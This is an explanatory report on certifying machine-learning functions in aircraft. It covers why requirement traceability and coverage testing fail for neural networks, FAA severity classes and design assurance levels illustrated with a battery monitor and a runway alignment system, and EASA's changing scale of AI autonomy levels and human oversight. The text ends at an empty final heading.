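# Building up AI assurance in aircraft by autonomy level and hazard: from battery monitoring to runway perception

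## Why learned software needs its own assurance, and what building up in stages means

In aviation, assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Today's methods were developed for software that people write line by line. Aircraft makers now also want functions built with machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until it reproduces the patterns in data. Such a model might estimate how worn a battery is or find the runway in a camera image. Aviation has no settled way to show that such functions are safe enough to fly.

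One response is to work in stages. Engineers first try new assurance methods on learned functions that can do little harm and have little authority over the aircraft, then extend them to functions whose failure could destroy it. The reasons for this approach lie in how the established methods work and where they stop working.

### How engineers assure conventional software

Before an aircraft can enter service, a regulator must certify it, which means formally finding that the aircraft and its equipment meet the safety rules. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The central rule for equipment is that it must perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating conditions, meaning all the known conditions, normal and abnormal, in which crews will use it (quoted in *AFE 87*, a study of machine learning in aircraft by Redman, Ward and Carrico,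 2020). The rule does not specify how to show this, so the manufacturer needs a means of compliance, a method that the regulator accepts for showing that a rule is met. For digital equipment, manufacturers normally follow industry standards, including ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE International, for the development of aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, for software.

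Both standards work from written requirements. Engineers begin with what the aircraft must do, derive from that what each system must do, and continue down to each item of software. For each item, high-level requirements state what the software must achieve, and low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code directly from them. Engineers maintain traceability by recording links at every step, so that they can follow each requirement down to the code that fulfils it and each piece of code back up to the requirement that justifies it.

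In an invented example, the crew must have warning before fuel runs short. The fuel system must therefore light a lamp when less than 200 kilograms remain and an engine is running. To meet that requirement, a line in the program compares the fuel reading with 200, checks the engine and switches the lamp. A reviewer who finds the number 200 in the program can trace it back through these requirements to the reason for it.

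Testing follows the same links. Engineers derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. Its main use is to expose code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer left in a branch that switches the lamp off whenever the landing gear is down. No requirement mentions the landing gear, so no test aims at that branch, and the coverage figures show that it never ran. Goodloe notes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that the most critical software must reach a strict form of coverage called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must make every decision in the code, and every condition within it, come out both true and false, and they must show that each condition can change the decision's result by itself. For the lamp, three tests are enough: low fuel with the engine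 running (lamp on), ample fuel with the engine running (lamp off), and low fuel with the engine stopped (lamp off).

According to Redman and colleagues, requirement-based tests and readable code together support the claims that the software meets its requirements and does nothing else. These claims matter because safety analysts include no failure rate for software when they calculate how likely an aircraft system is to fail. They assume that a sufficiently rigorous process, with the rigour set by the consequences of failure, has kept out the design errors that matter.

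### What a neural network does to the chain

A neural network is a function with many numerical weights that are the product of training on data. Redman and colleagues illustrate the idea with a very small one. It has three inputs, three hidden layers of six neurons each, and two outputs. Each neuron multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple activation function. With a common choice of activation function, a neuron that receives the values *a₁* to *aₙ* with the weights *w₁* to *wₙ* puts out

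max(0, *w₁a₁* + *w₂a₂* + … + *wₙaₙ*),

so that a negative sum becomes zero and a positive sum passes unchanged. Because every neuron connects to the whole of the layer before it, the network has 3×6 + 6×6 + 6×6 + 6×2 = 102 weights. During training, an algorithm feeds in examples, compares the outputs with the right answers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. No person chooses any of the 102 numbers.

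Suppose one weight comes out at 0.37. A reviewer who asks where that value came from will learn only that the error was low when training stopped. The weight has no task of its own but contributes to the output for a wide range of inputs. A second training run from a different starting point could yield quite different weights and much the same performance. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) observes that learned values do not usually correspond to physical requirements.

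According to the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the conventional chain fails at one link, between the written requirements and the trained network, because the designer can neither derive requirements that describe the network directly nor show that the network covers the requirements above it. Engineers can still break down aircraft requirements in the usual way above that link, and below it they can still use ordinary software methods to check that the code on board computes exactly the network that came out of training.

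The sources differ a little on what takes the place of low-level requirements in learned software. For the FAA, it is the learned algorithm itself. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), a report by GE for the FAA, instead treats the training data as roughly analogous to low-level requirements. The second view is more useful to an assessor because people can inspect data and set standards for them, but can learn almost nothing from reviewing a list of weights.

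Data are still a poor specification. The requirement "below 200 kilograms" covers every possible value, whereas a thousand examples cover only a thousand cases, and the network's behavior on any other input has to be inferred. Redman and colleagues add that a training set may have gaps, that it is not guaranteed to represent the inputs the aircraft will encounter, and that changes to an input too slight for a person to notice can make a correct output wrong. A person reviewing the images could therefore miss details that affect the network's output.

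### Why coverage stops being informative

Coverage fails differently, because it becomes too easy to achieve. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can produce 100% coverage of a neural network. The program that runs the network is little more than a loop of multiplications and additions, with the weights as stored numbers, and any input sends values through every neuron. In the small network above, the only real decision in the code is whether a sum is negative. Among 18 hidden neurons, some sums will usually be negative and others positive, so one input can exercise both outcomes. An engineer could therefore have full coverage and still know almost nothing about how the network handles other inputs.

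The landing-gear branch in the lamp program was easy to catch because the unwanted behaviour had its own lines of code, whereas in a network, wanted and unwanted behaviour share the same weights.

Researchers have proposed test coverage measures for neural networks. A common one requires choosing test inputs until every neuron has been active at least once. Goodloe considers this not difficult to achieve and not very meaningful. The small network supports his view. Each of its 18 hidden neurons can be active or silent, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 conceivable combinations, and each combination amounts to a different formula from inputs to outputs. Not all of them can occur, but a handful of inputs could activate every neuron while testing only a handful of the formulas that do.

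Pruning deletes the weights that contribute least to a network's output. Redman and colleagues report that developers can often remove more than 90% of a network with little loss of performance, and they compare this to removing dead code. The comparison is limited because pruning selects weights that have little effect, whether or not a requirement calls for them. The remaining weights could still produce a rare but dangerous response.

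Redman and colleagues describe limits to making up the difference with either more testing or mathematical proof. They rely on Butler and Finelli's 1993 argument that tests alone cannot in practice provide the confidence that safety-critical software needs. They also describe Reluplex, a proof tool that had verified properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons but in 2020 could not handle networks that process images.

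Goodloe sees a more fundamental obstacle than size, which is that developers may be unable to write down the requirement they need to prove. A proof of correctness shows that if a program starts in a state where some condition ψ holds, it ends in a state where a requirement φ holds, so someone must be able to state φ. In his example, the developers of a classifier for pictures of birds may have many gigabytes of examples and still have no statement of what makes a bird a hummingbird.

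He does not think this rules out every learned function. Engineers built collision-avoidance systems before neural networks existed, so they can specify what a learned version should do and check it against that specification. The difficulty is greatest for perception functions, which interpret sensor data such as camera images, and designers want machine learning most for these functions.

### From a recognised gap to a missing method

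*AFE 87* concluded in 2020 that current guidance is necessary but insufficient for machine learning. It came out of a project at the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research consortium, with members from Airbus, Boeing, GE Aviation, the FAA and NASA, among others. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), subtitled a statement of concerns, compared the existing software, hardware and system standards with the way developers build learned systems, and outlined what a new standard would have to provide. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the two documents as finding that traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own.

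In 2024, the FAA said it expected its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems, because they specify results, but found the guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate. Learned systems therefore lack a means of compliance with the regulations. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA-published report on work from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

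### Learned AI and learning AI

All of this concerns models that stay fixed after training, which the FAA calls learned AI. Every aircraft carries the same weights on every flight until the manufacturer issues a new version, which needs its own assurance. Learning AI, by contrast, keeps changing in operation. Nobody can assess each version in advance, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, including the possibility that the system learns something false and gets worse.

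The FAA regards learning AI, which continues to learn in service, as a research topic. Redman and colleagues had already concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that do not learn in service, though manufacturers could still collect data in flight and use it to train the next version on the ground. All the functions in the rest of this report are learned AI.

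Fixing the weights makes a network repeatable, so the same input gives the same output, but does not restore the chain of requirements. An engineer can read all 102 weights of the small network and still not know which inputs will give wrong answers.

### Building up in stages

With no accepted list of evidence, somebody has to try candidate methods on actual functions, and some of those methods will turn out to be inadequate. It is better to discover this on a function whose failure is only a nuisance. The standards also require less evidence where less is at stake, which makes a first attempt feasible while the methods are immature. A function's authority matters too, because a pilot can disregard bad advice, but there may be nobody in a position to disregard a bad output from a function that steers by itself. The staged approach therefore starts with functions that have little authority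 and minor failure consequences, and moves up as the methods improve. The FAA has adopted the same principle for functions of low and high criticality.

A GE research programme for the FAA followed this plan. It began with a battery monitor in a flight recorder's backup power supply, and its stated aim was to build up on simpler, less critical functions before attempting perception. It ended with a runway alignment system. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies a revised form of the same arguments to this hypothetical system, which uses camera images to align an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. The paper classes the system's failure as catastrophic.

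The plan makes it sound much more certain than it is that methods proven at the lowest stage will also work at the highest. The lowest stage is a convenient place to start because it demands less, but for the same reason a method can succeed there without solving the problem that makes the highest stage hard. For the battery monitor, conventional practice did not require GE's engineers to write low-level requirements, which are the link that a neural network breaks. The 2026 report acknowledges that the minor consequences of failure and the fairly simple operating conditions of the earlier case had limited the scope of its arguments.

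## How the consequence of a failure sets the assurance level

Engineers decide how rigorously to develop a function before they design any software for it. In a functional hazard assessment, a standard early step for aircraft systems, they work out how a failure of the function would affect the aircraft and the people aboard, give that effect one of five severity ratings, and derive the required rigour from the rating. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA kept this assessment for learned systems on the grounds that engineers can already use existing standards to judge an algorithm's criticality and assign its assurance level. GE's engineers followed the conventional method in SAE's ARP4761 for both the battery monitor and the runway system.

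### From a function to a severity class

The assessment begins with a list of functions, such as supplying power to the flight data recorder. The list describes what each function does for the aircraft but not how it works, so the choice between a neural network and a mechanical gauge doesn't matter at this stage. The current guidance for large transport aeroplanes is the FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Under this guidance, manufacturers make the assessment early and update it as the design develops.

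The engineers fill in a worksheet for every function. Paul and colleagues describe each column of theirs in the 2026 report. For small aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (AC 23.1309-1E, 2011) includes a sample worksheet for the attitude display, which shows pilots whether the aircraft is banking and whether its nose points up or down.

The engineers first write down how the function can fail. GE's worksheet covers two basic types of failure, partial or total loss of the function and undetected malfunction. For example, an attitude display can go blank or show level flight while the aircraft is banking.

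They then consider each failure in every phase of flight. GE's list has eight phases, from standing at the gate through taxi, take-off and cruise to landing. A blank display at the gate delays a departure, but in cloud it could make the pilots lose control of the aircraft. If a failure's severity varies by phase, they give each phase with a different severity its own line.

The next column describes the effect on the aircraft, the crew and the occupants, including whether the crew would notice the failure and what they could do about it. In the FAA's sample, losing only the main attitude display is rated major, because the pilots can use a standby instrument, though this adds to their work. Losing every attitude display is catastrophic in an aircraft approved for instrument flight, because the pilots would probably lose control. Misleading attitude information is also catastrophic, because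 pilots who do not know it is wrong will follow it.

The remaining columns list the severity class, the lowest assurance level it permits, the justification for the class, and the planned verification method.

Wrong output is often more dangerous than no output. In the FAA's list of typical failures for light single-engine aeroplanes, total loss of the altitude display is hazardous, while a misleading altitude is catastrophic. For a thrust indicator, total loss is minor and a misleading reading is hazardous. This is a problem for neural networks, which produce an output for any correctly formatted input and often give no sign when it is wrong.

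The classes depend heavily on judgement. The FAA expects engineers to consider anything that would make a failure worse, such as bad weather or a long diversion, and anything that would make it milder, such as a second system that does the same job. They may count on the crew to correct a failure only if the crew would recognise it and could realistically act in time. They must also consider combinations of failures, because failures that are minor or major individually can be catastrophic together. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to agree the classes with it early.

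### The five classes and their probability targets

The table gives the five classes for large transport aeroplanes. The definitions and probabilities come from AC 25.1309-1B, an FAA circular that replaces a 1988 version. It describes one acceptable way to comply with the FAA's revised rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), but manufacturers may propose others. The design assurance levels (DALs) come from the summary of DO-178C in *DesCert* (2022), a study of how to design software for certification.

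| Severity class | Effect of the failure | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety, though passengers may be inconvenienced | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or slight increase in crew workload; some physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins or significant increase in workload; physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
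| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins; a crew too overloaded to be relied on; or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

Analysts calculate the average probability per flight hour by dividing the number of times they expect a failure condition to occur over the whole fleet's life by the fleet's total flying hours. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aeroplanes and each flies 50,000 hours, for a total of 50 million hours. At 10⁻³ per hour, a minor failure condition would occur about 50 times in the life of each aeroplane. At 10⁻⁵, a major one would occur about 500 times across the fleet, or once for every two aeroplanes. At 10⁻⁷, a hazardous one would occur about five times across the fleet. At 10⁻⁹, the expected number of occurrences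 of a catastrophic one is 0.05, which means about a one in twenty chance that it ever occurs in the fleet.

Each target applies to a single failure condition, and the FAA does not treat them as strict limits. It may accept a calculated value up to three times the target for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, and it does not ask for a calculation for minor ones.

The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. It generally does not accept calculation alone as evidence that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable. The manufacturer has to justify the assumptions and data behind the calculated probability and support it with engineering judgement.

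### How the levels relax for small aircraft

The link between severity and assurance level is looser for small aeroplanes. AC 23.1309-1E, which the FAA still lists as active, divides these aeroplanes into four classes, mainly by weight and engine type. The table gives the maximum probability per flight hour and the DAL for the primary system that performs a function. Secondary systems can often have a lower level. For minor failures, every class has a maximum probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour and Level D.

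| Aeroplane class | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: typically one piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁴, C | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁶, C |
| II: typically several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁶, C | 10⁻⁷, C |
| III: typically over 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁷, C | 10⁻⁸, B |
| IV: typically commuter aeroplanes | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁷, B | 10⁻⁹, A |

The FAA derived the figure of 10⁻⁶ from accident records. Light single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility from operational and airframe causes. Failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of these, or one per 100,000 hours. The FAA assumed that such an aeroplane has about ten failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the total equally among them:

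10⁻⁴ × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each condition.

The target therefore holds new light aeroplanes to roughly the safety record that the existing fleet already had.

The FAA accepts this because, it argues, most accidents in light aircraft come from pilots' decisions, often made without a clear picture of the terrain or the weather. Better displays and terrain warnings reduce such accidents, but owners will not install them if certification makes them too expensive. The FAA points to a demonstration programme in Alaska, where it credits the four classes with a significant safety benefit and lower accident rates. On this reasoning, a terrain warning developed to Level C prevents more deaths than one developed to Level A, because more owners can afford it.

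As a result, the assurance level alone does not indicate how severe a failure would be. Misleading attitude information can kill everyone aboard either a light aeroplane or a commuter aeroplane, yet the primary display needs Level C in the light aeroplane and Level A in the commuter aeroplane. Developers could therefore introduce learned functions whose failure would be catastrophic at a lower assurance level, in aircraft that carry fewer people. They would gain experience with such functions but not with Level A evidence.

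### What each level requires

ARP4754 assigns a level first to the function (FDAL) and then to each item of hardware or software that performs it (IDAL). An item normally takes the level of its function, although independent backups sometimes justify a lower one. For software, DO-178C lists the objectives for each level, such as checking that the requirements are verifiable and that the tests cover them.

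*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the number of objectives as 71 for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D. Level E has none. Some objectives require independence, which for verification means someone other than an item's developer must check it. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, counts 33 such objectives at Level A, 21 at B and 8 at C.

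Level A demands more than Level B, even though their totals are almost identical, because it requires more independent checking, which is costly, and a higher standard of testing. In the fuel-lamp program from the previous section, one line switches the lamp on if fuel is low and the engine is running. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement, and a single test with the lamp on does that. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, which takes a second test with the lamp off. Level A requires stricter coverage, which takes all three lamp tests from that section. The difference in the number of tests grows quickly in programs with thousands of decisions.

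The step from Level D to Level C adds the most objectives. Unlike Level D, Level C requires developers to write low-level requirements and to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. These are the two parts of the conventional method that work worst for neural networks.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a learned system can meet the Level D objectives despite major incompatibilities between machine learning and traditional development. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) examines 23 Level C objectives for a system that reads airport signs. It leaves out objectives that Level D already includes and those that machine learning hardly affects. The developers met 14 of the 23 directly, covered four by testing the network model instead of the executable code, and justified the last five through the architecture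 of the surrounding system.

### Why an assurance level is not a failure rate

Level A is a grade for the work that developers do to find and remove mistakes in software. The 10⁻⁹ in the same row is the target rate for a failure condition of the aircraft, such as the loss of all attitude displays. Readers can easily mistake it for the failure rate of Level A software, because the two appear together and Rapita Systems' table of the levels has a column headed "failure rate".

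The FAA distinguishes failures from errors. A pump fails when it wears out, and engineers can estimate how often that happens from service records. Software does not wear out, but an error in it gives the same wrong result whenever the triggering conditions arise. Engineers cannot estimate how often that will happen for an error they have not found. They can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many possible states, so the FAA accepts a disciplined development process instead.

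An FAA calculation shows where this matters for a learned system. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, the first of which can stay hidden. If the probability that the hidden failure is already present is 1 in 1,000, and the second failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the combination occurs at 10⁻⁹ per hour and meets the target. The hidden failure could be a failed battery monitor, and the second could be the loss of the battery. If the monitor is a simple circuit, the 1 in 1,000 figure can come from its failure records and the interval between inspections.

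If the monitor is a neural network that misjudges old batteries, no comparable figure exists. Its error rate on test data is a poor substitute, because it depends on how many old batteries the test data include. The multiplication also assumes the two events are independent, but an old battery is more likely to fail, and if the training data contain few old batteries, the network is also more likely to misjudge it. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless they are shown to be independent, and a single failure must not be catastrophic.

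### One battery monitor in three settings

In GE's 2023 comparison of candidate functions, Paul and colleagues listed the hazard level of a battery monitor as "Varies by Application". To see how much it varies, suppose that one network, with the same weights, is used in three systems. In each, it estimates the battery's charge and wear from sensor data, and it wrongly reports that the battery is healthy when it is about to fail.

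A backup battery keeps the flight recorder running for ten minutes after the aircraft loses normal power. If the battery is flat, investigators may lose the last minutes of data from an accident, but the flight itself is unaffected. Paul and colleagues rate this use as minor and assign it Level D.

The second setting is backup power for avionics, the aircraft's electronic equipment. In the version that Paul and colleagues considered for the last phase of the programme, the monitor switches the avionics to backup power when it detects that the primary battery is failing. They give no severity class, so the classes that follow are inferences from the FAA's definitions. If the network misses the failure, the avionics stay connected to the failing battery. If an independent warning alerts the crew and they can switch to backup power by hand, major is a reasonable class, because they have significantly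 more work but keep their instruments. The FAA also classes the loss of a failure warning as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

Without the independent warning or the manual switch, the same mistake could leave the pilots in cloud with blank displays. The FAA's list for light aeroplanes rates total loss of electrical power as catastrophic if the primary flight instruments depend on it. The monitor's inferred class therefore rises from major to catastrophic without these safeguards, even though neither is part of the network. The opposite mistake, treating a healthy battery as faulty, would probably be minor as long as the crew could switch back.

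The third setting is a hybrid-electric aircraft, where the monitor switches propulsion from the battery to a fuel-based system. Paul and colleagues noted in 2023 that battery degradation in such aircraft can lead to a catastrophic loss of thrust, but they did not rate the monitor itself. By inference, the severity of a missed failure depends on the phase of flight. In cruise, the crew may have enough height and time to switch to the fuel-based system themselves, which would make a missed failure major or hazardous. Just after take-off they may have neither, which would make it catastrophic. The worst phase determines the function's assurance level, so the network would need Level A on a large aeroplane and, under the 2011 guidance, Level C on a light single-engine aeroplane.

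### What counts as a stage

The same network can therefore belong at the bottom of the scale or at the top. Perception does not always belong at the top either. For example, the runway sign classifier interprets camera images, and its developers worked to Level C. A stage has to be defined by a function and its setting, including the type of aircraft, the phase of flight and what the crew can do when something goes wrong. Describing battery monitoring as a low stage is accurate only for a particular battery with a particular job.

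This complicates the comparison between the two ends of GE's programme. Moving from the recorder battery to runway alignment raised the severity from minor to catastrophic, but it also replaced a fairly simple estimation task with the interpretation of images. If a method worked poorly on runway alignment, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible. Moving the battery network into hybrid-electric propulsion would have raised the severity while leaving the basic task much the same. Both of the other battery settings were candidates for the last phase, but GE chose runway alignment.

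A manufacturer also could not simply reuse an approval from one battery application in another. Going from Level D to Level A adds 45 objectives, and a propulsion battery operates under different loads from a recorder's backup battery.

Severity also depends on how much the system is allowed to do. In the FAA's list for light aeroplanes, an undetected autopilot malfunction is major if the autopilot has limited authority over one axis of movement, hazardous if it has limited authority over several, and catastrophic if its authority is unlimited. A designer can therefore reduce the severity of a function's failure by restricting its authority, without changing the algorithm.

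## How levels of autonomy are defined

The five severity classes do not measure how much authority an autopilot has, although that authority affects how severe its failure would be. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the counterpart to the FAA, has a separate scale for authority, which applies only to systems that contain AI. The scale runs from systems that inform a person to systems that operate without human involvement. EASA has revised the definitions several times since 2020, so a level is hard to interpret without knowing the year of the document it comes from.

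### EASA's six levels

The full scale appears in Concept Paper Issue 2, the non-binding guidance on machine learning that EASA published in March 2024. The scale builds on a 2000 model of automation by Parasuraman and colleagues, who divided work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. For each function, EASA considers whether the system supports a person or performs the function automatically. If the function is automatic, the level depends on how much authority the end user keeps, meaning the ability to make decisions without the system's approval. The end user is the person who works with the system in operation, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller.

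| Level | What the system does | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Sorts the safety notices for a flight so that the pilot sees the critical ones first |
| 1B: human assistance | Helps the end user choose a course of action | Full | Suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically, while the end user can check every decision and stop every action | Full | Continues an automatic landing or breaks it off, subject to the pilot's override |
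| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Makes some decisions relatively independently and exchanges tasks with the end user, who can still intervene | Partial | Acts as a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, while the end user can override selected decisions after an alert | Limited | Flies one of a fleet of drones, whose operator can end its flight after an alert |
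| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no end user involved | None | Keeps a drone safe after it loses the link to its operator |

The examples for 1B to 3A come from Issue 2. The other two come from EASA's earlier roadmaps. The notices fit 1A because Issue 2 lists sorting information as one of the uses at that level.

A system is at level 1B rather than 1A if it helps the pilot make a choice. A camera system that points out another aircraft is at 1A, but it would be at 1B if it also proposed a turn. A system stays at 1B even if it shows the pilot only some of the possible options. This classification is lenient, because a pilot who never sees the best option has less control than the term "full authority" suggests.

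The next boundary, between 1B and 2A, is the least clear. EASA says in its overview that the end user carries out all actions at Level 1, but in a later note it allows automatic action at that level and calls it irrelevant to the classification. Yet 2A includes systems that carry out a decision the pilot has already made, such as setting the aircraft up for landing. The authority column doesn't distinguish the two levels, because the end user has full authority at 1A, 1B and 2A. EASA's rule for doubtful cases is to assume the higher level.

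At 2A, designers fix the division of tasks in advance, while at 2B the person and the system can change it during the flight. The set of tasks the system can receive is still fixed. In EASA's example of 2B, a pilot and a system share the work of descending an aircraft. The system manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes, the pilot manages attitude and trim, and neither interferes with the other's tasks.

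A system reaches Level 3 when the end user can no longer intervene in everything it does. At Level 3A, the end user can override the system only when safety requires it, usually because an alert has flagged a problem. The difference between Levels 3A and 3B is whether the operation has an end user.

A system keeps one level for its whole life, based on its highest capability. For example, an assistant that sorts notices for most of a flight and sets the flaps automatically in the last ten minutes is a 2A system throughout. On the usual scales of automation, by contrast, a system's level can change with the phase of flight or when equipment fails. EASA also tells manufacturers to classify the main task that the person and the system share, rather than the system's small internal functions. Otherwise, a minor calculation that nobody was meant to supervise could push a simple advisory system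 up to Level 3.

### How the definitions changed

The first version of the scale, in EASA's Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0 (2020), had five categories. Level 1 covered "routine" assistance (1A) and "reinforced" assistance (1B). At Level 2A a human performed a function and the machine monitored, while at 2B the machine performed it and the human monitored. Level 3 covered machines that operated without human intervention, although people would still take part in design and oversight.

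EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) redefined Level 1 by the kind of help the system gives and Level 2 as cooperation or collaboration. It also split Level 3 by whether a human could override the system. Issue 2 kept the names for Level 2 but redefined Level 3. A system that a person can override at any time now belongs at Level 2, and Levels 3A and 3B differ in whether a person is present.

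The same product can therefore have different levels in different years. A system that watches a pilot's approach and warns if the aircraft is too fast matched 2A in 2020, because the human performed the task and the machine monitored. Under Issue 2 it is 1A, because it only supplies information. An automatic landing system that the pilot supervises has moved from 2B to 2A. Anyone comparing research projects by EASA level has to check which edition the researchers used.

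The expected dates have also changed. In 2020, EASA planned to publish its first guidance for Level 3 in 2024, and it cited industry forecasts that autonomous commercial air transport would arrive in about 2035. By 2023, EASA expected advanced automation to arrive gradually between 2035 and 2050, and full autonomy probably after that.

### Proposed Issue 3 and Level 0

EASA (2026) released draft guidance for Level 3 on 3 June 2026, in Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, and accepted comments until 12 August. Its consultation page still lists the document as proposed, so Issue 2 remains the last completed edition. Neither issue is law. The first draft rules, from November 2025, cover only systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet responded to the comments on those rules in September 2026, and a second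 proposal will adapt them to particular areas of aviation.

The scale now has a Level 0. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September, EASA (2026) defined it as AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct contact with an end user and no link to decision-making. The paper attributes all four levels to Roadmap 2.0, but the 2023 text of that roadmap has only Levels 1 to 3. Level 0 seems to have been added in Proposed Issue 3. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post explaining the draft's opening chapters, describes Level 0 as part of the draft and gives the example of a system that processes sensor data in the background. According to mefby, Level 0 differs from Level 1 only in having no direct contact with an end user.

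Under Issue 2, a background system of this kind did not fit neatly into any level. It resembled 1A in what it did, but it had no end user, which is the defining feature of 3B. The new Level 0 puts it at the bottom of the scale, which suits its lack of authority.

### What a higher level adds to the assurance work

At every level, EASA expects a manufacturer to start by describing how people will use the system. The manufacturer lists the end users, their responsibilities and the training they are assumed to have, then sets out who does which tasks. The description must also cover situations where the system works badly. The AI level then helps determine which further objectives apply.

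At Level 1, much of the added work concerns explanation. Issue 2 separates the explanations that engineers, regulators and accident investigators need from those that end users need. Roadmap 1.0 illustrates the first kind with a network that sorted pictures of wolves from pictures of dogs. It was fairly accurate, but it had learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Only a study of the features inside the network might expose such a mistake. A pilot has no use for that detail in flight. If the system suggests a radio frequency, the useful explanation might be that the aircraft is about to enter the next controller's airspace. The explanation has to appear before the pilot needs to respond, so EASA's definition of explainability includes timing as well as detail.

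Level 2 makes the person a supervisor, so the manufacturer also needs evidence that people can supervise the system. At 2A, the system must give feedback on what it has decided and done. At 2B, it must also communicate well enough for it and the person to share an understanding of the situation and reassign tasks as that understanding changes. EASA's guidance for this level also covers spoken interaction and the handling of errors and failures. The September paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little. An override switch is weak evidence of control if tests show that pilots rarely notice when to use it.

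At Level 3, a person or a system has to take over the supervisor's job. mefby reports two arrangements in Proposed Issue 3. With remote oversight, a person at a distance steps in when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, which suits operations where no person is present, an independent "operational oversight system" is designed to do what a watchful human would do. Both are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight. In 2023, EASA thought the article might need amending before autonomous products could be allowed.

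Neither arrangement removes the original difficulty. In practice, a remote operator intervenes only when alerted, so the assurance depends on detecting the network's mistakes, and networks often give no sign of them. For delegated oversight, engineers must specify in advance what a watchful human would have noticed. That is manageable for a drone leaving its permitted area, which a position check can catch, but much harder for a runway that looks wrong in a way nobody anticipated. EASA also acknowledged that Level 3 would need a new answer on who is accountable, whereas under Issue 2 the end user remains accountable for the operation at Levels 1 and 2.

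### Why the FAA has no AI autonomy scale

The FAA treats AI as a computer algorithm and rejects the idea of the machine as a team member. One of the guiding principles in its 2024 roadmap is to avoid personifying AI. The FAA uses no separate scale of AI autonomy and leaves questions about automation to the existing human-factors rules, which already address many of them. For large aeroplanes, for example, US regulations require flight-crew equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task, whether or not the equipment contains a neural network.

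This avoids an oddity in EASA's approach, which would give an AI level to an automatic landing system built with machine learning but not to a conventional one with the same authority over the aircraft and the same disconnect switch for the pilot. Conventional systems flew for decades before anyone proposed building one with machine learning. If the hazard comes from the system's authority, both kinds need the same human-factors evidence, and a scale of authority doesn't measure a hazard that comes from the learning.

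The FAA's wording also keeps responsibility with people, whereas "collaboration" suggests a colleague who shares the blame. EASA is at least partly aware of this problem. It refers to "shared situation awareness" between pilot and system, but adds in a note that AI systems have only a representation of the situation, not awareness of it.

Without a scale of autonomy levels, the FAA lacks a common vocabulary for the role of the human. Each applicant has to describe the system's authority from scratch, which makes projects harder to compare. In EASA's scale, "Level 2A" means that the system acts and the pilot can stop it. EASA can attach objectives to that label and use it for air traffic control, maintenance and drones as well as cockpits. The FAA's existing rules also assume a flight crew, so they suit a machine-learning system that advises airline pilots but are a poor fit for an aircraft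 with no crew.

For systems with a crew aboard, the FAA's approach is better because it holds learned and conventional automation to the same standard. EASA's scale becomes more useful towards Level 3, where the old assumptions about the crew no longer hold, but its guidance for that level is still a draft.

### Why autonomy and severity are separate scales

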